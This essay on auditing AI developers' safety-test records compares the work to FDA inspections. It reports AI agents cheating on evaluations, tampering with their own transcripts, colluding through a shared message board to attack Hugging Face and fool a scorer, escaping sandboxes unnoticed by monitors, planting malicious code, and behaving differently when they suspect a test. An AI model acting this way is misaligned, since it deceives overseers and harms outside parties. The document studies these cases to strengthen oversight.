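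Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so if someone had misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely", nobody would have found out. A drug laboratory that repeats only its failing tests creates a similar bias. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers, since one table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

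METR also objected to drawing the conclusion from the survey. Even if people still chose the direction of research, models that ran all the experiments could speed up AI progress enormously, so an entry-level researcher's job might be the wrong thing to ask about.

METR decided that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating an important field of research. These are good reasons, but nobody deciding in February whether the model was safe to release had the evidence from public use.

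### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR's figures can depend heavily on how it treats the underlying runs. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, to estimate the model's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can handle.

METR gives a model software tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time a skilled person would need for each task. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of 11 hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 11 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

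GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

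| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An example shows how the same runs can give such different results. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each task length and cheats more often on the long tasks.

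| Time a person needs | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures | Success rate, cheating fails | Success rate, cheating discarded | Success rate, cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 hours | 14 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 82% | 85% |
| 16 hours | 8 | 8 | 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 2 | 14 | 4 | 10% | 33% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50 percent between 4 and 16 hours, at about 10 hours if interpolated on a logarithmic scale. If METR discarded the cheating runs, the rate would fall to 50 percent at about 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate never falls to 50 percent in the range tested, so any estimate requires extending the curve beyond the data.

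The choice matters most for the long tasks, which also have the most effect on a capable model's horizon. Discarding the cheating runs leaves only 6 of the 20 attempts at the longest tasks in the example. In the real tests, it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval was so wide. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, because a model may cheat mainly when it can't find an honest solution.

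Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the work as instructed, but may understate what it could have done if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden test suite is also a skill. METR had adopted its usual method before it saw these results, which gives some protection against choosing the most convenient figure. But a summary that gave only "11.3 hours" would have concealed how much the figure depended on how METR counted cheating.

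METR published all three estimates but considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. As with Opus 4.6, the conclusion rested on other evidence, in this case the long-term trend in AI abilities and further test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Working from the logs

METR came closest to the position of an FDA inspector in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but agents began leaving messages in a shared software store, and about 1,200 eventually used it as a message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently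 to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe their methods in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

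On the first two visits, the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss activity that nobody has yet recognized as part of the attack. After they pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one, based on a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

The reviewers could then test how complete the new collection was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. From this they estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events,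 like the time sheets and door records at Cetero.

OpenAI said that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the reviewers saw no sign that it had. But in about 7 percent of them, an agent had tampered with the transcript to make it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples the reviewers found were small experiments and easy to spot, though they could not rule out more skilful tampering. This problem has no close parallel in drug testing, because the product being tested cannot falsify records as an analyst can.

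Most of the transcripts were also too long for people to read, often millions of words or word fragments long. The reviewers had to rely on AI agents to search and summarize them, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 percent of the attackers. The reviewers caught no deliberate deception, but were not confident they would have noticed it.

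OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers could not collect data directly from the company's computers, and they could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the attackers because OpenAI had shut it down. They could still reconstruct how the agents organized the attack and why they joined it, which nobody could have done from a table of benchmark scores.

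### Who approves the review

The developers also had some control over what METR published. Anthropic could redact confidential details from both 2026 reviews described above or veto either one. It asked METR to make one minor point in the sabotage review less revealing and redacted nothing from the review of automated research. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. It still warned the public not to treat the work as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

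For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR kept the right to state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it took no payment apart from the computing credits. METR admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by the substance of its findings.

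Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but it allowed METR to publish serious criticism of its evidence. Still, we can't learn from published reviews how often a company would veto a more damaging one. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would notice if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

A company may also not request an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

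### Reporting the best score

In September 2026, OpenAI raised some of the published scores for its Astra model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). On one benchmark, the published score depended on the harness, the set of tools a model can use for its tasks. Astra scored 63 percent with the benchmark's standard harness, still well ahead of any other model then publicly available. OpenAI said that "things like harness, reasoning level and other factors inform evals."

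OpenAI disclosed its general approach in a note on its announcement, which said that the scores were the maximum at any level of effort (how much reasoning the model does before it answers). A reader who saw the note would know that OpenAI had selected the best results, but not how much the selection had raised the scores.

Some of the benefit may be luck. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60 percent at each of five effort levels, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 62.3 percent. If a competitor reports a single run, the comparison will favour the company that reported its best of five.

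Whether the maximum is misleading also depends on the test. For a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon, reporting the highest score is cautious because a determined user may also find the best settings. But the highest score makes a model look safest when the test measures the share of harmful requests it refuses.

None of these cases is evidence of fraud like that at Able or Synchron. Anthropic summarized a survey incorrectly, METR had to make a judgement about runs that involved cheating, and OpenAI selected its best scores and said so. In the attack on Hugging Face, the evidence of tampering concerned the agents, not OpenAI's staff.

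Outside reruns of one benchmark also give little reason to suspect that developers invent their scores. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own. Anthropic had reported 74.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, and Epoch got 73.2. DeepSeek had reported 71.5 for R1, and Epoch got 71.7. Mistral's score for one of its models was 2.7 points lower than Epoch's. Chance could easily explain these differences. But Epoch compared only one model from each developer, and GPQA is unusually easy to repeat because outsiders can obtain the questions and answers. They can't repeat Anthropic's staff survey, or a sabotage test whose prompts and grading instructions the developer keeps private.

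## Tracing an AI safety claim to its records

A reviewer with access to a developer's records could check a private safety test much as FDA inspectors check a clinical trial. AI researchers have proposed or tried several of the eight steps below, usually one at a time, and the rest are inferred from FDA practice. No published review of an AI developer appears to have covered all eight.

| Step | Closest FDA practice | Standing in AI |
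|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the claims that carry the decision | Auditing the results that mattered most in a drug's development | Proposed |
| 2. Preserve the records | Archives of raw data, audit trails | Researchers have required complete records for their own studies. Freezing a developer's records before a review is an inference |
| 3. Match the tested model to the released one | Reserve samples | OpenAI has proposed that test reports describe the tested system. An independent match is an inference |
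| 4. Recompute the figure | Check of factual integrity | Inference |
| 5. Reconcile it with the run list | Check of contextual integrity | Inference as a routine step, though METR did something similar at OpenAI |
| 6. Read a random sample of transcripts and all exclusions | Sampling plans for patients' records | Sampling tried on public benchmarks. Reading all exclusions is an inference |
| 7. Check the grader | Review of how analysts redrew chromatogram peaks | Tried on public benchmarks |
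| 8. Record the effect on the claim | Recomputing a trial without the doubtful data | METR has done this in its reviews |

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI agent that works on a company's computers without asking a person to approve each action. The developer tests the agent on office tasks in a simulated company and counts a run as harmful if the agent takes an action such as deleting files without permission, using a colleague's password or breaking out of the test environment. According to the system card, the agent took harmful actions in 12 of 400 runs, or 3.0 percent. The developer had set a limit of 5 percent, so it concludes that the agent is safe enough to release.

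### Choosing the claim and securing the evidence

A system card may contain hundreds of figures, and many of them could be wrong without changing the decision to release a model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic divided its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reviewer could check whether the conclusion would still hold if a given claim were false. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has proposed claim-by-claim checks inside developers and announced a first pilot with OpenAI (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). In the invented case, the reviewer could easily choose the 3.0 percent to trace, because it is the only figure the developer compares with its limit.

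The developer should preserve the records of every run before the reviewer asks about any particular one. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents that drew on more than 31,000 runs, labeled a run only if the task files, the agent's actions, the result and the grader's records were all available. Those records are a useful minimum. The developer could also give the reviewer a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code computed from their contents that would almost certainly change if anyone altered them. The hash would reveal only changes made after the reviewer received it. The tested agent should not be able to edit the logs, since some of OpenAI's agents tampered with their own transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face.

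Next, the reviewer has to establish that the developer tested the model it is releasing. Where FDA would test a reserve sample, the reviewer can compare hashes of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that largely determine how the model behaves. If the hashes match, the weights are almost certainly identical. But a model with the same weights can behave differently if its instructions, tools or safety filters change, so the reviewer has to compare those too. If the hashes differ, the two versions may still behave alike, since developers often change the weights by compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. The reviewer could then ask for some of the tasks to be rerun on the released version.

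A match can also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a developer adjusts the model or its software. It proposes that the conclusions expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

### From 12 in 400 to 30 in 418

In the invented case, the weights and settings match. The reviewer runs the developer's analysis code on the 400 verdicts, then counts the "harmful" verdicts separately, and gets 12 both times. The published figure therefore has factual integrity.

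The run list, however, contains 460 runs. The reviewer reads the transcripts of all 60 that the developer left out.

| Runs | Number | Harmful | In the system card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 400 | 12 | Yes |
| Excluded because the simulation crashed | 42 | 0 | No |
| Excluded as "invalid" | 18 | 18 | No |
| All runs that did not crash | 418 | 30 | No |

In the 42 crashed runs, the agent had done nothing harmful before the simulation failed. In the other 18, it broke out of the test environment, and staff marked the runs invalid because the agent was no longer working on its task. That reason has some logic, but the developer's definition of harmful behavior includes breaking out. With those 18 runs included, the rate is 30 out of 418, or 7.2 percent, which is over the limit.

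A confidence interval would not have revealed the omitted runs, because it accounts only for chance variation among the runs the developer counted. The 95 percent interval for 12 out of 400 is about 1.7 to 5.2 percent, and the corrected rate is well outside it.

The 42 crashed runs matter less, because the reviewer doesn't need to know how they would have ended. The rate across all 460 runs would be 6.5 percent if none of the 42 had turned harmful and 15.7 percent if all of them had, and both figures are above 5 percent.

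The reviewer should also find out when staff wrote the rule on invalid runs. If they wrote it before the test, they probably just failed to think through what it would exclude. Writing it after seeing the results would be close to repeating a drug test until it passes.

Exclusions are normal in research, and some researchers report them well. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a study of AI agents on very long software tasks, started its failure analysis with 746 failed trials and excluded 141 that had crashed and 79 that offered little evidence. An AI reader found cheating in 15.4 percent of the remaining 526, or about 81. Including the 79 low-evidence trials would put the share between about 13 percent, if none involved cheating, and about 26 percent, if all did. Readers can calculate this range because the researchers published the counts.

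Whether an exclusion is reasonable also depends on the claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could break out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in the weakest sandbox, the model succeeded in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64 percent of its runs in the test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs there. The 45 percent figure is the better guide to what the model can do, while the 16 percent figure is the better guide to how often it will escape unnoticed when asked.

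### Is the run list complete?

A list can be incomplete even if nobody means to deceive. After learning that Claude models might have broken into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set because they had to assemble records for METR, and they found it before METR had reviewed those records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

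The best check on a list is a separate record of the same events, like the message board that METR compared with OpenAI's transcripts. For an ordinary safety test, the developer's computing bills might provide that record, much as stocks of ingredients can reveal an unreported batch of tablets. If an average run in the invented test uses 2 hours of computing, 460 runs should use about 920 hours. A bill for 930 hours would allow for few hidden runs, but a bill for 1,300 would need an explanation. The method is an inference from FDA practice, and it is crude because runs vary in length and staff may have used the same account for other work.

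### How many transcripts to read

The corrected rate still depends on the grader's verdicts, which the reviewer can check by reading transcripts chosen at random. If a proportion *p* of the runs are mislabelled, the chance that *n* transcripts include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer has to read about 3/*p* transcripts, which is 60 if 5 percent of the labels are wrong, 300 if 1 percent are, and 3,000 if 0.1 percent are.

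This formula suits a large collection. A small one requires reading fewer transcripts, because the reviewer never reads the same one twice. If 1 percent of the 400 reported runs were mislabeled, a reviewer who read 211 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 4. If the reviewer agrees with every label in the 211, there are unlikely to be more than three wrong labels among the rest. Even if all three were harmful runs that the grader had missed, the rate would rise only from 7.2 to 7.9 percent.

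Like FDA's inspectors, readers may miss an error in front of them. If they notice a share *s* of the errors they come across, their chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. With 300 transcripts and 1 percent of labels wrong, the chance falls to 91 percent for readers who notice 80 percent of errors and to 78 percent for readers who notice half. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) assumed that people notice 80 percent of flaws and AI readers 50 percent. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5 percent takes about 75 clean transcripts if people read them and about 120 if an AI does.

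This check fails if the developer chooses the transcripts. A dishonest developer could leave out every mislabelled run, and honest staff might skew the sample nearly as badly by picking transcripts that are short and easy to follow. The reviewer should therefore draw the random numbers after the developer has frozen the list.

An incomplete list causes the same failure. In the invented case, someone who read all 400 reported transcripts without error would still have arrived at 3.0 percent, because the 18 runs that would have changed the figure were not among them.

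Reading transcripts at random is also a poor way to find rare events. If one run in 10,000 contains a catastrophic action, 300 random transcripts have only a 3 percent chance of including one. The reviewer would have to search the whole collection for particular signs, which in practice means using AI.

### What AI readers find

Mohl and colleagues cite tests in which a single task can use 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments), far more than people can read. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI models to search transcripts for cheating, broken tools and other reasons to distrust a score.

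Mohl and colleagues describe an earlier AISI review of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused about 30 percent of its tasks. The model entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so a reader who looked only at pass rates could have mistaken unwillingness for inability. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compiled 21,730 runs, AI readers exposed an error in the software supporting one agent, but only after the researchers had finished testing that agent.

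Mohl and colleagues built their own AI readers and found verified flaws in five widely used benchmarks. In one task in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the agent was supposed to run three programs to produce a graph and then report its labels. Instead, it opened the plotting program and copied the labels from the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, some agents found the human programmers' fix in the project's history. Each of these would have counted as a success in a system card.

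AISI uses an AI monitor to look for models cheating in its security tests, and checks the monitor against cases that staff found by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing results on what a model can do.

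### What AI readers miss

Mohl and colleagues measured their readers' errors against human judgements. Sensitivity is the share of flawed transcripts that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of sound transcripts that it does not flag.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | GPT-5.4: specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
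| Unclear answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Task open to guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

A specificity of 84 percent produces many false alarms when most transcripts are sound. Suppose an AI reader with the accuracy in the table's first row searched the 418 invented runs for harmful actions. It would flag about 21 of the 30 harmful runs and about 62 of the 388 harmless ones. People could read those 83 transcripts and discard the false alarms, but they would not learn of the 9 harmful runs the AI had missed unless they also read some transcripts it hadn't flagged.

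*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked a sample of flagged transcripts by hand. That measures how many alarms are false, but not how many problems the AI overlooked. Mohl and colleagues had people read both flagged and unflagged transcripts, which is better. But those people could see the AI readers' verdicts, and might have agreed with them less if they hadn't. The AI readers were also older than the best models now available, and the researchers had not tried to maximize their performance.

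Using two AI readers helps somewhat. When Mohl and colleagues counted a transcript as flagged if either model flagged it, they caught 78 percent of the broken-tool cases, but specificity fell to 83 percent. Giving the reader the full transcript may also help. They cite a study in which an AI auditor found 91.7 percent of a benchmark's known flaws with full transcripts and 83.3 percent without them. This is slight evidence, because those percentages could reflect finding 11 of 12 flaws instead of 10. On a second benchmark, where the auditor had only transcript summaries, the benefit was inconsistent.

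The grader in the invented case is an AI model, and the reviewer can check it with the same methods. The reviewer should label transcripts before seeing the grader's verdicts, and should note whether the grader's errors mostly make the agent look safer. The grader's instructions also matter. *BenchShield* points out that benchmarks differ on whether a failed attempt to cheat counts as cheating. If an agent tries a colleague's password and it doesn't work, one grader may record a harmful action and another may record nothing, and both could be following their instructions.

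### Recording the effect on the claim

In the invented review, the reviewer concludes that the rate is 7.2 percent rather than 3.0, which exceeds the developer's limit, so the test no longer supports releasing the agent to work without human approval. The reviewer has not shown that the developer meant to deceive anyone, or that the agent would be unsafe if a person approved its actions. If the limit had been 15 percent, the omission would not have changed the conclusion, but it would still have been a reason to check the developer's other figures.

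Real corrections can be just as large. METR's first estimate of the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle was about 13 hours. People then read the transcripts and found that some of the successes came from cheating, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The example comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which recommends that outside evaluators report:

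- the claim that the test is meant to support
- what the tasks involve
- the tested system, including its tools, safeguards and reasoning setting
- the budget, including time, tokens and repeated attempts
- the methods used to draw out the model's best performance
- checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and signs that the model recognized the test, and how confirmed cases affected the score

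This would help a reviewer with most of the steps above, but the list doesn't include a count of every run started, so an evaluator could follow it and still omit the 18 runs. OpenAI addressed the list to outside evaluators, though developers could report their own tests the same way. It also left unresolved how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, which the 3.0 percent was supposed to measure.

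Mohl and colleagues assessed the tests using the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which other researchers published in 2025. It has 30 criteria for whether a test measures what it should and 13 for how to report it. Reviewers can't check all of these from transcripts. For example, an error in the scoring program may leave no sign in the transcript.

### Sound records of the wrong test

Authentic and complete records can still mislead if the test doesn't measure the risk. The invented agent worked on short office tasks, so its 7.2 percent may not reliably predict what it would do over several days with access to a bank's payment system.

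AISI found a clear case of this problem after one of its security tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project, having reasoned that the person was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation and added facts to the model's notes showing that the person was real and unconnected to the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. After 16, it still continued the attack in every replay they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

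A developer that had tested this model only by asking it questions could have reported excellent results, each backed by a genuine transcript. An auditor who followed all eight steps would have confirmed the figures. Whoever chooses the claims in the first step therefore also has to ask whether the test resembles the situation where harm could occur.

A test's token limit can also make its results misleading. OpenAI cites an AISI security test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. A developer that stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what the model could do, even if its records were accurate.

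### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's report on AISI's latest figures, from December 2, 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report behind the figures, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The 96 percent comes from a single test and doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or acted on that possibility.

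If a model writes that it may be in a test, a reviewer can sort the runs by whether it did so. Suppose the invented agent wrote this in 300 of the 418 runs and took harmful actions in 6 of them, or 2 percent. In the other 118 runs it took harmful actions in 24, or 20 percent. If customers' real work rarely looks like a test, the rate in use might be closer to 20 percent than to the overall 7.2 percent. The reviewer couldn't be sure, though, because the tasks that prompted these remarks may also have offered fewer opportunities for harm.

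Transcripts can't show how often a model suspected a test without writing it down. In simulated scenarios based on the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2 percent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the share of runs in which the model already suspected a test could be between the two figures or outside them.

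Models' written reasoning may become less informative. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has not measured how often they leave content out without being instructed to.

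Researchers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found such signs in about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1 percent of real conversations with Claude. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI judge score this kind of internal evidence. In 43 percent of transcripts from its behavioural audit, the judge linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without a clear estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results slightly or disregard them.

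A model's suspicion that it is being tested could have a large effect on its results. In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from better detection of tests. Further checking of those transcripts would not settle the question.

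Suspicion can also have no visible effect, or make a model look worse. When Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, it found signs that the model recognized an alignment test in 52 percent of samples, yet the model still answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of the simulated scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent. A model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would avoid in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident for this reason, and said so beside the affected results.

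Researchers need new experiments to separate a model's suspicion that it is being tested from its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to weaken its response to being tested, and the model then behaved more as it does in ordinary use. A developer could run the invented test with and without such a change and compare the rates.

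Transcripts from real use largely avoid the problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used AI judges to examine about 8,600 real programming sessions. Agents seriously weakened checks on their work without permission in 1.9 percent of the sessions from a public collection, but in almost none of those from Zhang's organization, Transluce. The difference shows that such rates can depend heavily on who uses the agents and for what. These sessions also come too late to inform a decision about a model's first release, and ordinary programming gives an agent few chances to do something catastrophic.

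Sometimes an evaluator has to report that its tests can't support a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

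## Who could inspect AI records, and with what consequences

These checks require access to the developer's records. METR got access by invitation, on terms the developers partly controlled. FDA inspectors have a legal right to a drug company's records, and the company doesn't choose the inspectors. FDA can also delay its decision on a drug until it has the inspectors' findings, and it can stop reviewing a company's applications if the company's data seem unreliable. The table compares these powers with AI law in December 2026.

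| | FDA | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to see records | Entry to sites, relevant records, access to computer systems | Documents and other information on request, access to the model | Published frameworks, summaries, incident reports |
| Inspector the developer doesn't choose | FDA staff | AI Office staff, or experts the Commission appoints | None |
| Decision that waits for the findings | Approval | None, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later | None |
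| Sanction for unreliable data | Suspended review, loss of approval, prosecution | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", mostly those trained with the most computing power. These developers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The European Commission enforces the duties through its AI Office, which has had that power since August 2, 2026.

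The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention transcripts or run lists, but that phrase seems broad enough to include them. The Commission has to specify what it wants and why, so it has to know what to ask for, as FDA does with a remote request.

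Some transcripts should reach the AI Office without a special request. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signatories agree to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the office, and to supply more if asked. If a grader mislabelled 5 percent of the runs, five random transcripts would have only about a 23 percent chance of including one of them. The developer also draws the sample, so any runs missing from its list could not be selected.

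Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate the model itself, either because the information it has received is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access through an API (a software connection to the model) or other means, including source code. According to the law firm CMS, the draft detailed rules also mentioned model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

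New tests can partly substitute for old records. The invented office agent had a published rate of harmful actions of 3.0 percent and a corrected rate of 7.2 percent. If the Commission's experts ran 400 new tests and saw 29 harmful actions, the 95 percent interval would be about 5 to 10 percent, which would give them good reason to doubt the published rate. But they would still need the run list to tell whether the developer had left out runs, used easier tasks or tested an earlier version.

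Neither article mentions a right to enter the developer's offices, so a Commission official who wanted to follow up an unexpected finding would have to write another request.

A developer risks a fine if it refuses to cooperate, or if it intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, which is only about 11 days' sales, or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission asked for every run and the developer left out the 18 in which the agent broke out of its test environment, the information would be incomplete, and the Commission would not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone.

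### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, puts most of its duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

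SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it probably wouldn't cover an honest miscount. FDA, by contrast, can suspend its reviews over a pattern of careless errors.

The bigger weakness is that someone has to discover that a statement is false, and SB 53 gives no official a routine right to read test records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years, but that version is still a summary. The attorney general could demand transcripts in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to start one.

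New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties for a false statement or a missing report can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The legislature passed an earlier version in June 2025, which was rewritten along the lines of California's law after negotiations with the governor. That version would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. This would have come closer to preserving the original records, but it might not have shown how many runs a developer had started.

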